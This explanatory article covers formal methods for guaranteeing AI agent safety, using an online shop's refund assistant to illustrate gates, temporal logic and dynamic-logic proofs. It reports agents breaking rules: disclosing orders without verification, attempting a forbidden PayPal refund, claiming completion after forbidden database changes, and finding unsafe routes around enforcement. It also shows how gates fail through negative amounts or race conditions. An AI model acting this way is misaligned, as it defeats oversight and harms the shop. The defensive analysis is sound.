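# Formal safety properties for AI agent executions: blocking harmful actions versus forming true beliefs

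## Agents, executions and the two guarantees

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, chooses actions and other software carries them out. The actions may be looking up an order, sending an email or refunding a payment, and some do damage that nobody can undo. Researchers in formal methods, the part of computer science that proves mathematically how programs behave, have therefore started to prove guarantees about agents. Under such a guarantee, certain harmful sequences of actions never take effect, whatever text the language model produces. The guarantee does not cover whether the agent's beliefs about its situation are true. An agent can avoid every forbidden action even if nearly all its beliefs are false, and having only true beliefs does not prevent it from doing harm.

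### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, describes tool use, which turns that text into action, as a contract. An application's programmers list the available operations, called tools, and the input format for each. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. Ordinary code then runs the operation and includes the result in the next request to the model.

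*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt, and the model answers with a message for the user or a tool call. After a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model answers with a message for the user. Each prompt contains the conversation so far, which is the model's only access to earlier events in the run. When a conversation grew too long, an early version of Codex had the model write a summary to replace it. The model then worked from that summary, including any errors in it, and no longer had access to anything it left out.

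*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) divides an agent into a language model, a tool runner and a runtime. The language model maps one string of text to another. The tool runner holds the state of the tools, such as the contents of a database, and each call can change that state. The runtime connects the two by finding tool calls in the model's text and returning the tools' results as text. A false sentence in the model's output therefore changes nothing in the database until the runtime extracts a call from the text and the tool runner executes it, so engineers can intervene before then.

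An *execution*, or trace, is the sequence of states and actions that one run of an agent produces. *Soteria* (2026), a system for planning and enforcement, represents an execution as a list of tool calls with their arguments and results. A call that writes data also changes the environment's state. The *planner*, here the language model, proposes actions. The *gate* is the program that allows or blocks each proposed action before it takes effect. A *predicate* is a yes-or-no condition in a rule, such as "the item has arrived".

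Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, built simple gates that take the tool's name, the arguments and the current state of the database, and return "allow" or "reject". The gates contain no language model and write no data. After a rejection, the planner receives the reason and can try something else. The gates are useful because many tools are permissive. An airline's cancellation tool, for example, may check only that a booking exists before cancelling it, even where the fare rules forbid cancellation. On the airline tasks they studied, 78% of the observed failures of a small, cheap model left the database in a wrong state without any tool raising an error.

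A component's *belief* is a claim it acts on as if it were true, whether or not it is. The term doesn't imply that the component has a mind. For example, a gate that allows a refund because a warehouse database lists the parcel as "received" has the belief that the parcel was received. A planner also has a belief in this sense when its next action depends on a line in its prompt.

### A shop assistant with three rules

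Suppose an online shop runs an assistant that answers customers and issues refunds. Products of this kind are on sale. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) gives the example of an agent that looks up an order, processes a refund and updates the customer's record with no human involved. On November 30, 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced three more capabilities for its customer-service agents, as reported in PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). The imaginary shop sets three rules:

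- R1: verify the customer before reading an order.
- R2: refunds in a day never total more than 500 euros.
- R3: refund an item only if it has arrived back.

R1 closely resembles the retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. That policy requires the agent to locate the customer's account by email, or by name and zip code, before giving out order information. Kamath and colleagues describe an agent that failed to do this in a test on an earlier benchmark in the same series. A customer named Sofia Li asked to return a digital camera and supplied an order number. The agent immediately looked up the order and disclosed its details, even though it ran under DynaGuard, a gate that is itself a language model. The lookup was a well-formed call that broke the policy only because no verification came before it, so a gate that examined the call in isolation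 would have had no reason to block it.

R2 also depends on history. Refunds of 200, 180 and 150 euros each look harmless, but the third brings the day's total to 530. A gate for R2 therefore has to keep a running total. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) proposes a similar check for a shopping agent that must stay within a customer's budget.

Barke and Murali give their own example for R3. An agent looks up an order, checks the return policy and then requests a refund of 127. The gate requires the return status to be "received", finds "not shipped" and blocks the call. The agent then makes a new plan and requests confirmation of the return.

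A gate can check R1 and R2 from the agent's log, because the software that runs the tools records every verification, order lookup and refund as it happens. The gate enforces R1 by searching the log for a successful verification of the right customer, and R2 by adding up the day's refunds. The log is enough because both rules cover only what the assistant does. R1 requires the assistant to carry out a check, so a thief who has the customer's email address may pass that check without any breach of R1. R2 limits only the refunds that the assistant issues. If the shop wanted a ceiling on all refunds, including those that staff make by hand, the gate would need more than the assistant's log.

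R3 is about the parcel itself, but a log can at most record that somebody scanned it in. The clerk may have scanned the wrong box or an empty one, or the status may reach the database a day late. Some shops' tools may provide even less information. Barke and Murali point out that a prompt can instruct an agent to issue refunds even when none of its tools shows whether the item came back. A gate in such a shop can rely only on what the customer says.

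*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) presents a theorem that the system preserves its invariants, the conditions that every step must keep true, whatever the agents propose, even if the proposals come from hallucination or deliberate attack. The theorem does not cover the faithful recording of outside signals, which the paper explicitly assigns to the surrounding software. For the shop, a proof like this would establish that the assistant refunds an item only if the database lists it as arrived. Proving R3 also requires a premise about the warehouse, which no analysis of the assistant's code can supply.

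### Two guarantees and four outcomes

The shop's owner might want two guarantees. The action guarantee is that no execution breaks R1 to R3. The belief guarantee is that what the assistant believes about customers, totals and parcels is true.

The action guarantee covers every run the system could produce, including runs in which a customer lies or the model outputs nonsense. It also covers runs in which the gate itself malfunctions, which is a demanding condition. Reddy and colleagues configured their software to let a call through if the gate program crashed, to avoid blocking legitimate work. That may be sensible for an experiment on task success, but a shop that copied it would not have the action guarantee.

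The belief guarantee depends only on whether the assistant's beliefs match the facts, not on what the assistant then does. In all four cases in the table below, a customer wants an 80-euro refund for a jacket that is still in their hallway, so a refund would break R3. "Belief" here means the planner's belief about the parcel.

| | Belief true | Belief false |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm blocked** | The assistant correctly believes that the jacket has not come back. The customer pleads, and the model proposes the refund anyway. The gate finds no arrival record and blocks it. | The customer writes that the jacket arrived on Monday. The assistant takes this as fact and proposes the refund. The gate finds no arrival record and blocks it. |
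| **Harm not blocked** | The assistant correctly believes that the jacket has not come back. The customer pleads, and the model proposes the refund anyway. The shop has no gate, and 80 euros go out. | The customer writes that the jacket arrived on Monday. The assistant takes this as fact and proposes the refund. The shop has no gate, and 80 euros go out. |

Extending the stories from one run to all runs shows that neither guarantee implies the other. If a shop's gate never fails but its planner believes every customer, the shop has the action guarantee but not the belief guarantee. If the planner is never mistaken but the refund tool pays out on any well-formed request, the shop may have the belief guarantee without the action guarantee.

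An agent with accurate beliefs can still break the rules, because the belief guarantee does not ensure that it acts on those beliefs. In a test by Kamath and colleagues, a scripted customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account, without lying about the original payment method. The agent's instructions stated that refunds must go to the original method or to a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of 2025, attempted the PayPal refund anyway. With the gate in place, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

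The action guarantee depends on some true beliefs, because the gate in the top row of the table has to be right about the arrival record. These are the gate's beliefs, not the planner's, and it needs only one for each predicate in the rules. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical treatment of gates for tool-using agents, makes this dependence explicit, since one of its two senses of "certified" is enforcement relative to predicates whose answers it takes as given. The planner can be wrong about the customer's name, the weather and the shop's history without weakening the guarantee.

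A useless assistant can also satisfy both guarantees. One that never issues a refund satisfies the action guarantee, and one that forms no beliefs has no false ones. *Soteria* therefore distinguishes safe executions from useful ones, in which the environment ends up as the task intended, for instance with the correct refund issued. It is unsettled how often safe executions are also useful in practice. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review a study in which enforcement blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. They caution that this rests on a single study. When Reddy and colleagues added four gates to the small model, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% because the blocked calls were often the ones that would have spoiled the outcome, but the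 agent still failed more than half of its tasks.

### Why the gap is wide for language models

The two guarantees are more closely linked in a conventional refund program. The program stores its belief about a parcel in a variable, such as `arrived`, which a programmer can inspect, and the code that issues the refund tests that variable. When a language model is the planner, there is no such variable for a programmer to inspect or for the payment code to test.

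Language models produce false statements as fluently as true ones. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that chatbots sometimes fill gaps with invented answers that sound like company policy, and that courts, regulators and insurers leave businesses to bear the cost. An invented promise can do damage without a tool call, and R1 to R3 would not catch it. The retail policy in *τ²-Bench* tells the agent not to make up information, but this is only a prompt instruction, which the model may not follow. The assistant's own report is also weak evidence. Reddy and colleagues note that an agent may confidently announce that a task is complete after a forbidden change to the database.

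An agent can also form a false belief without making anything up. *SafeCommit* (2026), which concerns agents that keep memories between sessions, describes an agent with permission to delete files in a workspace. Its memory supports deleting a directory, but the memory is out of date because other people have since begun to share that directory. A refund assistant that remembers last week's parcel status could go wrong in the same way.

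Looking inside the model helps less than one might hope. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three mid-sized open-weight models the same simulated scenarios in two forms: as a question whether to allow or block an action, and as a choice among tool calls. In some cases a model correctly judged that the action should be blocked and still ranked it above the alternatives. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on the judgment task and applied it unchanged to the choice task. The probe could still separate safe from unsafe cases, so the information was present when the models chose. Its best scores for the three models were 0.875, 0.840 and 0.756, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

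However, when Chen and colleagues altered the internal activity to push the judgment towards "block", the preference for the unsafe action barely changed. The shift was only 1.0% to 3.6% as large as the one they produced by altering, with equal strength, the activity that drives the choice itself. The experiment measured preferences among listed options in a simulated workspace, and the judgment was about whether a policy forbade an action, which is not quite the same as a belief about a parcel. Still, the result gives the shop's owner a reason for caution, because the 80 euros could go out even if a probe correctly detected inside the planner that the jacket had not come back.

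## Writing safety rules in temporal logic

To prove that no run of the shop's assistant breaks R1 to R3, engineers need an exact definition of breaking a rule and a language in which each rule has only one meaning. In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists developed both for programs that run at the same time and share data. The steps of such programs can interleave in too many ways to test every one.

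### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the properties people want to prove about such programs into two kinds. A safety property requires that something never happens, and a liveness property requires that something does happen, for example that the program finishes. Lamport's first example was a buffer with room for a fixed number of messages, which one process fills and another empties. Its safety property was that the first process never adds a message to a full buffer and the second never takes one from an empty buffer. R2 has much the same form, with euros in place of messages.

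Alpern and Schneider turned these descriptions into definitions in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. A property P is the set of executions that comply with the rule. In the definitions below, αβ means the finite sequence α followed by the infinite sequence β.

- P is a *safety property* if every execution outside P has a finite beginning α such that αβ is outside P for every β.
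- P is a *liveness property* if for every finite sequence α there is some β such that αβ is in P.

The α in the definition of safety is a *bad prefix*, a sequence of events after which no continuation can make the execution compliant. The event that completes the prefix need not be harmful in the ordinary sense, but it must occur at an identifiable point. For R2, that event is the refund that takes the day's total above 500 euros.

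A liveness property has no bad prefixes. Suppose the shop promises that every customer whose return has arrived will eventually get a refund. However long a customer has waited, a refund tomorrow would still keep the promise. If the shop adds a 14-day deadline, the promise becomes a safety property, because a log showing a fifteenth day without a refund is a bad prefix.

Many rules belong to neither class. One example is "verify the customer, and read no order before that". It combines a safety property (the assistant reads no order before verification) with a liveness property (verification eventually happens). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property splits in this way: it is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the idea can be explained with prefixes:

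1. Let S contain every execution whose finite beginnings can all still be continued into P. S is a safety property, and it contains P.
2. Let L contain the executions in P and all executions outside S. An execution that is in both S and L must be in P.
3. L is a liveness property. Take any finite beginning. If some continuation of it is in P, that continuation is in L. If none is, every continuation is outside S and therefore in L.

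The theorem covers rules that judge one execution at a time, and not rules that compare several.

The safety and liveness parts of a property call for different proofs, as Alpern and Schneider (1987) showed in *Recognizing safety and liveness* for properties that a finite-state machine can recognize. A safety proof finds an invariant that holds at the start. A liveness proof typically finds a quantity that falls as the program makes progress and cannot fall forever, such as the number of customers still waiting. Kamath and colleagues use an invariant argument for their agent system. If the trace so far satisfies the rules and the system returns a tool call, the trace with that call added satisfies them too. If the system fails to find a compliant call in a fixed number of attempts, it returns an error, so the theorem does not guarantee that the agent finishes its task.

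### The operators and their meaning on a trace

*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) expresses such properties with two operators, G for "always from now on" and F for "eventually", where the future includes the present. For example, G(request → F granted) means that whenever a request occurs, the system grants it then or later. The arrow means "if ... then" and is true whenever its left side is false. Pnueli avoided explicit time variables ("for every time t₁ there is a later time t₂ ..."), considering them more powerful than necessary and likely to obscure the reasoning.

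The paper had no operators for the past, although the older logic that Pnueli adapted did. According to *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991), later logics added "next", "until" and "since". This family is called *linear temporal logic*, or LTL, because it treats each execution as a single line of steps. The rules for the shop also need the past operator "once", written O below. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes on checking programs as they run, uses P for a similar operator.

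| Formula | Reading | True at step i if |
|---|---|---|
| G p | always p | p is true at step i and every later step |
| F p | eventually p | p is true at step i or some later step |
| p U q | p until q | q is true at step i or some later step, and p is true at every step from i up to that one |
| O p | once p | p is true at step i or some earlier step |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first step.

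### Finite traces, the past and data

Pnueli was thinking partly of operating systems, which ideally never stop, but an agent's run usually ends. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) therefore uses LTLf, a version of LTL for finite traces in which "always" means up to the last step and "eventually" means by the last step. Software can translate any LTLf formula into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads the trace one step at a time and accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula.

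While a run is in progress, a formula may be false of the trace so far and become true later. For example, G(request → F granted) is false while a request is waiting to be granted, but would become true if the request were granted at the next step. Xiao and colleagues therefore distinguish four verdicts: satisfied for now, violated for now, satisfied whatever happens next, and violated whatever happens next. A trace with the last verdict is a bad prefix. If the run ends before the request is granted, the verdict "violated for now" becomes final.

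The software in *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) can check a rule such as "every search is eventually followed by a citation" only after the run, because no unfinished trace can refute it. Before each tool call, the software checks only the rules that the trace so far could already have broken. By contrast, a trace can refute a rule like R2 at any time but cannot confirm it while further refunds are possible. Bollig's monitors return "true", "false" or "?", and for R2 the result would stay at "?" until a refund broke the limit.

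Past operators suit agents because a decision about the next action must be based on what has already happened. They can also keep a rule from requiring more than intended. If the shop wrote R1 with "until", as "read no order until the customer is verified", the formula would require a verification in every run, even when a customer only asks about opening hours. With "once", the rule becomes "if the assistant reads an order, it has at some point verified the customer", which a run with no order lookups satisfies. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that enforces rules on agents' tool calls, has an "at some earlier point" operator for such rules. On a recorded trace, VIGIL can expand such a rule into a finite formula without temporal operators and pass it to an automatic solver.

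R1 must also distinguish between customers. In plain LTL, "verified" is a single yes-or-no predicate, so verifying Ana would permit the assistant to read Ben's order. *First-order* temporal logic adds variables and the quantifier ∀, which means "for every". *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent's typical obligation in this form: for every object, an irreversible action on it requires an earlier approval for the same object. Elkoussy and Perez evaluate such a rule by collecting the relevant values from the trace, substituting each one into the formula and checking each result separately.

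R2 also requires arithmetic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, points out that past-time LTL with only yes-or-no predicates cannot add up numbers. One remedy is a finite encoding. If the shop counts in cents, an automaton could have one state for each total from 0 to 50,000 and another for "over the limit". This works but is clumsy, and the shop would have to rebuild the automaton whenever it changed the limit. Variables alone do not solve the problem. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that one family of first-order checking tools can test whether two values are equal but not which is larger.

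Xiao and colleagues handle sums outside the logic. Their software updates a counter at each step, and the formula contains only a comparison, such as "the counter is at most 500". Because the software can evaluate that comparison at every step, the temporal part remains ordinary LTLf. *SoK* mentions an alternative, a *metric* first-order logic with sums, whose operators carry time limits such as "once within the last 24 hours". The shop then has to decide what "in a day" means. Two refunds of 400 euros, one at 11 p.m. and the other at 1 a.m., comply with a limit per calendar day but break a limit per 24 hours.

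### The three rules on one trace

Suppose that R2 applies per calendar day and that a trace covers one day of the assistant's work. The rules use these predicates and one counter:

- verified(c): at this step the assistant successfully verifies customer c.
- read(c): at this step the assistant reads an order that belongs to customer c.
- refund(i): at this step the assistant refunds item i.
- arrived(i): item i has arrived back at the warehouse.
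- total: the sum in euros of the assistant's refunds so far that day, including any at this step.

The three rules are then:

- R1: `G ∀c (read(c) → O verified(c))`
- R2: `G (total ≤ 500)`
- R3: `G ∀i (refund(i) → arrived(i))`

All three have the form "always" followed by a condition on the present and the past. Barke and Murali match typical agent rules to logics. They likewise assign "authenticate the customer before retrieving the order" to LTL, and they assign spending limits to logics with counting or arithmetic.

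The formula for R1 allows a verification at 9 a.m. to permit an order lookup at 6 p.m., perhaps in a different conversation. Dantas and colleagues give a formula that avoids this, `G (¬auth → ¬access)`, where ¬ means "not". It forbids access whenever the agent is not currently authenticated. If the shop used a predicate like `auth` and made it false at the end of each conversation, the assistant would have to verify the customer again in the next one. "Verify the customer before reading an order" could mean either rule.

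Now suppose Ana asks for refunds on a coat for 200 euros, boots for 250 and a scarf for 100. The coat and the scarf are in the warehouse. The boots are still in her flat, but the database lists them as arrived because a clerk scanned someone else's box under her return number. The assistant has issued no other refunds that day.

| Step | Action | Total | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify Ana | 0 | holds so far | holds so far | holds so far |
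| 2 | Read Ana's order | 0 | holds so far | holds so far | holds so far |
| 3 | Refund the coat, 200 euros | 200 | holds so far | holds so far | holds so far |
| 4 | Refund the boots, 250 euros | 450 | holds so far | holds so far | **bad prefix** |
| 5 | Refund the scarf, 100 euros | 550 | holds so far | **bad prefix** | already broken |

At step 1 the assistant reads no order and refunds nothing, so the left sides of R1 and R3 are false and both rules hold. At step 2, read(Ana) is true, so R1 requires verified(Ana) to be true at this step or an earlier one, and it is true at step 1. At step 3 the coat has arrived and the total is 200, so no rule is broken.

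At step 4, refund(boots) is true and arrived(boots) is false, so steps 1 to 4 are a bad prefix for R3. If Ana posts the boots the next morning, the shop may lose nothing, but the execution still breaks R3 because the refund came before the boots did. A shop willing to receive the item after the refund would need a different rule, `G ∀i (refund(i) → F arrived(i))`. This is a liveness property, and step 4 would not permanently break it because the boots could still arrive.

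For R2, steps 1 to 4 are not a bad prefix, because the assistant could stop issuing refunds at 450 euros. The refund at step 5 brings the total to 550, so steps 1 to 5 are a bad prefix. Even if Ana paid the 100 euros back within the hour, the trace would still contain a step where the total exceeded 500.

These verdicts depend on how the log divides the run into steps. Barke and Murali describe an agent that acquires a resource, such as a file, and delegates work on it to a second agent. The log may record the first agent's release of the file either before or after the second agent's work. A rule against acquiring a resource twice without a release in between can hold for one version of the log and fail for the other. The shop has a similar choice with R2, because it could count a refund towards the total when the assistant requests it or when the bank pays it.

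### Two readings of R3

The shop's software can check only the database, not the parcel itself. Let recorded(i) mean that the database lists item i as arrived. R3 then has two readings:

- R3 about the parcel: `G ∀i (refund(i) → arrived(i))`
- R3 about the record: `G ∀i (refund(i) → recorded(i))`

The database lists all three items as arrived, so Ana's trace satisfies the rule at every step if the rule is about the record, but violates it at step 4 if the rule is about the parcel. A proof about the record is therefore not necessarily a proof about the parcel.

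The missing premise about the warehouse is that the record is right:

- A: `G ∀i (recorded(i) → arrived(i))`

Given A, the reading about the record implies the reading about the parcel. Whenever the assistant refunds an item, the reading about the record guarantees that the database lists the item as arrived, and A then guarantees that the item has arrived.

A is weaker than the claim that the database is accurate. It rules out records of parcels that never came, but it allows for parcels that came but are not yet in the database. If the warehouse enters returns a day late, customers wait longer, but R3 still holds on both readings. The argument uses A only at steps where the assistant issues a refund. If a clerk corrects a false entry before anyone acts on it, A is false for that trace, but the refunds still comply with R3 read as a rule about the parcel.

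Xiao and colleagues build the distinction into rules they call contracts. Each contract has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent, and an agent fulfills the contract if each of its executions either satisfies the guarantee or violates the assumption. In one of their examples, a policy service must supply valid authorization data, and the agent must then keep refunds within the authorized limit. If the shop used A as the assumption and R3 about the parcel as the guarantee, the refund for Ana's boots would count as a failure of the environment rather than the assistant. This helps assign responsibility, but the shop has still given a refund without having the boots.

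Their software can detect a failed assumption only if it can evaluate the predicates in it, such as tests of tool results, permissions and counters. It could not detect the failure of A because it cannot evaluate arrived(i). *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* similarly concludes that enforcing history-dependent rules requires each log entry to have a trustworthy origin.

### Logics for agents whose outputs vary

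A language model given the same prompt twice may make different tool calls, so an agent in a given state has many possible futures. An LTL formula applies to each future separately. *Branching-time* logics, of which computation tree logic (CTL) is the best known, treat the futures as a tree and add two quantifiers, A for "on every path" and E for "on some path". The formula `AG (total ≤ 500)` means that no path ever breaks R2, which is equivalent to requiring every execution to satisfy the LTL formula. With E, CTL can also express requirements that LTL cannot. For example, `AG (recorded(i) → EF refund(i))` means that whenever the database lists item i as arrived, a refund remains possible. An assistant that can never issue refunds satisfies R1 to R3 but fails this formula. A log contains only the path that the agent took, so checking CTL requires a model of the whole system. Dantas and colleagues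 cite AgentVerify, which places the language model inside a finite-state machine as a component with unpredictable outputs and checks CTL formulas on the result. In such a model, "possible" means only that some output would lead to the refund, and the real language model may never produce that output.

*Probabilistic* logics add numbers to the tree. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) has formulas such as "with probability at least 0.999, the total never exceeds 500 euros". Such formulas suit agents that can't be given an absolute guarantee, but checking them requires estimates of the probabilities in the tree. Dantas and colleagues report that ProbGuard derives these estimates from recorded traces. In tests on autonomous driving, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms, and with household agents it reduced unsafe behavior by 65.37%. The estimates hold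 only while the agent and its users behave as they did in the recordings, and a fraudster who finds a prompt that makes the agent break a rule will use it repeatedly. Small probabilities also add up. If each conversation has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking a rule, a shop with 20,000 conversations a day should expect about two violations daily.

Agent researchers mostly use the non-probabilistic logics. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 13 use temporal logic, about four each use theorem proving and graphs or automata, and only ProbGuard uses probabilistic methods. Another nine use heuristics, such as a second language model as judge, which provide no formal guarantee. Most of the temporal-logic studies use LTL. Two use signal temporal logic, a version for continuous measurements such as a robot's speed, which also measures how close a run came to breaking the rule.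 The counts are approximate, because a repeat of the search found 11 relevant studies the review had missed. The main search also ended in May 2026, before Elkoussy and Perez's work with variables and Xiao and colleagues' work with counters.

Five of the 13 temporal-logic studies cover translating English into formulas, which remains a weak point. Language models produce well-formed LTL more than 90% of the time, but the formula often has the wrong meaning. One translation tool was 44.4% accurate when it worked alone and 86.11% accurate when it could ask the user about ambiguous phrases. Asking helps with a rule like R3 because both of its readings are well-formed translations of "refund an item only if it has arrived back". A tool that chose the reading about the record without asking would have left out assumption A.

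## Dynamic logic, and treating the language model as an arbitrary choice

A temporal formula such as R2 describes acceptable traces but not the software that produces them. To prove that the shop's assistant never breaks R2, engineers also need a description of that software from which they can derive the rule. Dynamic logic puts the program and the rule into one formula. It also has a simple way to represent an unpredictable component, which suits an agent that uses a language model as its planner.

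### Programs inside formulas

Dynamic logic grew out of earlier work on proving ordinary programs correct. Hoare (1969) introduced the notation P{Q}R, which means that if condition P is true before program Q starts, condition R is true when Q finishes. Pratt (1976), in *Semantical Considerations on Floyd-Hoare Logic*, connected such statements to modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. Instead of a single operator for "necessarily", dynamic logic has one for each program. If α is a program and A is a condition:

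- `[α]A`, read "box α A", means that A is true in every state in which α can end.
- `⟨α⟩A`, read "diamond α A", means that A is true in at least one state in which α can end.

The formulas `[α]A` and `⟨α⟩A` differ because a program may have several possible outcomes from the same starting point. Each can be defined from the other, since `⟨α⟩A` is the same as `¬[α]¬A`. Hoare's `P{Q}R` becomes `P → [Q]R`.

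Zhang (2026), in *On A Parameterized Theory of Dynamic Logic for Operationally-based Programs*, gives the example `x ≥ 0 → [x := x + 1] x > 0`, where x is a whole number. The program `x := x + 1` raises x by one. One can check the formula by replacing x in the final condition with the expression the program assigns to it, which gives x + 1 > 0. This follows from x ≥ 0. The same substitution works for any assignment.

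Fischer and Ladner (1979), in *Propositional Dynamic Logic of Regular Programs*, isolated the part of the logic that does not depend on numbers or variables. They build larger programs out of smaller ones with four constructs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic* lists a rule for each, where ↔ means "exactly when" and ∧ means "and":

| Program | Meaning | Rule |
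|---|---|---|
| `α ; β` | do α, then β | `[α ; β]A ↔ [α][β]A` |
| `α ∪ β` | do either α or β | `[α ∪ β]A ↔ [α]A ∧ [β]A` |
| `B?` | go on if B is true, otherwise fail | `[B?]A ↔ (B → A)` |
| `α*` | do α any finite number of times, including zero | `[α*]A ↔ A ∧ [α][α*]A` |

Familiar programming commands are combinations of these. "If B then α, else β" is `(B? ; α) ∪ (¬B? ; β)`, because only one of the two tests can succeed.

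The rule for repetition is of limited use on its own, because its right-hand side contains `[α*]A` again. Proofs about loops therefore use an induction rule, which allows us to infer `A → [α*]A` from `A → [α]A`. If one round of α cannot make A false, then A is an invariant of α, and no number of rounds can make it false.

A box formula does not guarantee that the program finishes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a program that loops forever has no end states, so `[α]A` is true of it for every A. An assistant that freezes while serving its first customer would therefore satisfy any such formula.

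### The planner as an arbitrary choice

The assistant's gate is a few lines of ordinary code, which engineers can write directly in dynamic logic. They cannot do the same for the planner, because nobody has a usable description of how a language model arrives at its output. Dynamic logic lets them leave that description out by using the program `a := *`, which verification researchers call *havoc* and which can give the variable `a` any value.

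Fischer and Ladner already had this program, which they wrote as "x ← random". In *Dynamic Logic*, Harel, Kozen and Tiuryn consider the word "random" misleading because the program doesn't involve probability. A proof about a havoc program must cover every possible value, however unlikely. They recommend using such choices to model whatever the programmer doesn't control, such as a user's input or the actions of other processes. A language model's output is also outside the programmer's control.

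The rule for havoc is `[a := *]A ↔ ∀a A`, which means A is sure to be true after an arbitrary choice of a exactly when A is true for every a. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2026) proves that this rule and the rules for the four constructs are sound, using Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

For R2, let t be the total stored in the shop's database and a the amount that the planner proposes to refund. One step of the assistant is then:

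- choose: `a := *`
- allow: `(t + a ≤ 500)? ; t := t + a`
- block: `(t + a > 500)?`
- step: `choose ; (allow ∪ block)`

The planner proposes a refund amount. If the refund would keep the total within 500 euros, the software pays it and updates the total. Otherwise, it does nothing. The program `step*` covers a day's work but omits verifications and order lookups because they leave t unchanged. This gate checks a finished proposal, although some gates act while the model is still generating text.

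The `block` branch keeps the description realistic. A failed test has no end state, so a step with only the `allow` branch would describe an assistant that stops running at the first excessive proposal. Engineers also have to make sure that every test in the formula corresponds to a check in the real software. If the shop's software had no gate, the formula above would still be provable, but it would not describe that software.

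### The proof that the total stays within 500 euros

The proof works from the smallest parts of the step outwards.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `t + a ≤ 500 → t + a ≤ 500` | true of any statement |
| 2 | `t + a ≤ 500 → [t := t + a] t ≤ 500` | line 1, substituting t + a for t |
| 3 | `[(t + a ≤ 500)?][t := t + a] t ≤ 500` | line 2, rule for tests |
| 4 | `[allow] t ≤ 500` | line 3, rule for sequence |
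| 5 | `t ≤ 500 → (t + a > 500 → t ≤ 500)` | propositional logic |
| 6 | `t ≤ 500 → [block] t ≤ 500` | line 5, rule for tests |
| 7 | `t ≤ 500 → [allow ∪ block] t ≤ 500` | lines 4 and 6, rule for choice |
| 8 | `t ≤ 500 → ∀a [allow ∪ block] t ≤ 500` | line 7, which assumes nothing about a |
| 9 | `t ≤ 500 → [a := *][allow ∪ block] t ≤ 500` | line 8, rule for havoc |
| 10 | `t ≤ 500 → [step] t ≤ 500` | line 9, rule for sequence |
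| 11 | `t ≤ 500 → [step*] t ≤ 500` | line 10, induction rule |
| 12 | `t = 0 → [step*] t ≤ 500` | line 11, since 0 ≤ 500 |

Introducing the planner at line 9 does not change the proof, because line 8 already covers every amount. The proof still holds if the model misreads the customer, makes up a policy, or receives a prompt that a fraudster spent weeks designing to produce an unusual proposal.

R1 has a similar proof. The software keeps a set of customers it has verified and a set of customers whose orders it has read. The invariant is that everyone in the second set is also in the first. It holds at the start because both sets are empty, and the gate preserves it by allowing a lookup only for a verified customer.

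Because the planner's choices are arbitrary, no proof can assume that it will make useful proposals. The model covers a planner that proposes a refund of 600 euros at every step, so nobody can prove that any customer eventually gets money back. The formula `t = 0 → ⟨step*⟩ t = 80` is provable, but it only means that some series of proposals would bring the total to 80 euros.

### The stored total and the money paid

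Line 12 is about t, a number in a database, but the shop cares about the money that leaves its account. That amount can differ from t even when every line of the proof is correct.

The gate above has a hole of this kind. It checks that t + a is at most 500 but not that a is at least 0. Suppose the planner's first proposal of the day is a refund of −1,000 euros, and the payment service ignores negative amounts. The gate allows the refund and the stored total falls to −1,000, but no money moves. The planner can then propose a refund of 1,500 euros, which the gate also allows because it brings the stored total to exactly 500. The shop has now paid out three times its limit without violating line 12. Adding the condition 0 ≤ a to the gate closes the hole, but someone has to notice that it is missing. Harel and colleagues warn that specifications are as prone to bugs as programs.

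Errors can also arise outside the gate. If the payment service responds slowly and the software resends the request, the customer may receive the money twice while t rises once. Or if two copies of the assistant run at the same time, each may read a total of 300, allow a refund of 200, and write 500 to the database. The stored total is then within the limit, but the shop has paid 700. In the formula, nothing can happen between the gate's test and the update of t. The shop's engineers have to make that true of the database, for instance by locking the total during each refund.

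To cover the money actually paid, the engineers could add a variable p for that amount and prove a second invariant, p ≤ t. Together with t ≤ 500, this gives p ≤ 500. The proof assumes that each allowed refund of amount a raises p by at most a. This assumption is about the payment service, much as assumption A for R3 was about the warehouse. The negative refund violates this assumption because t falls by 1,000 while p stays the same.

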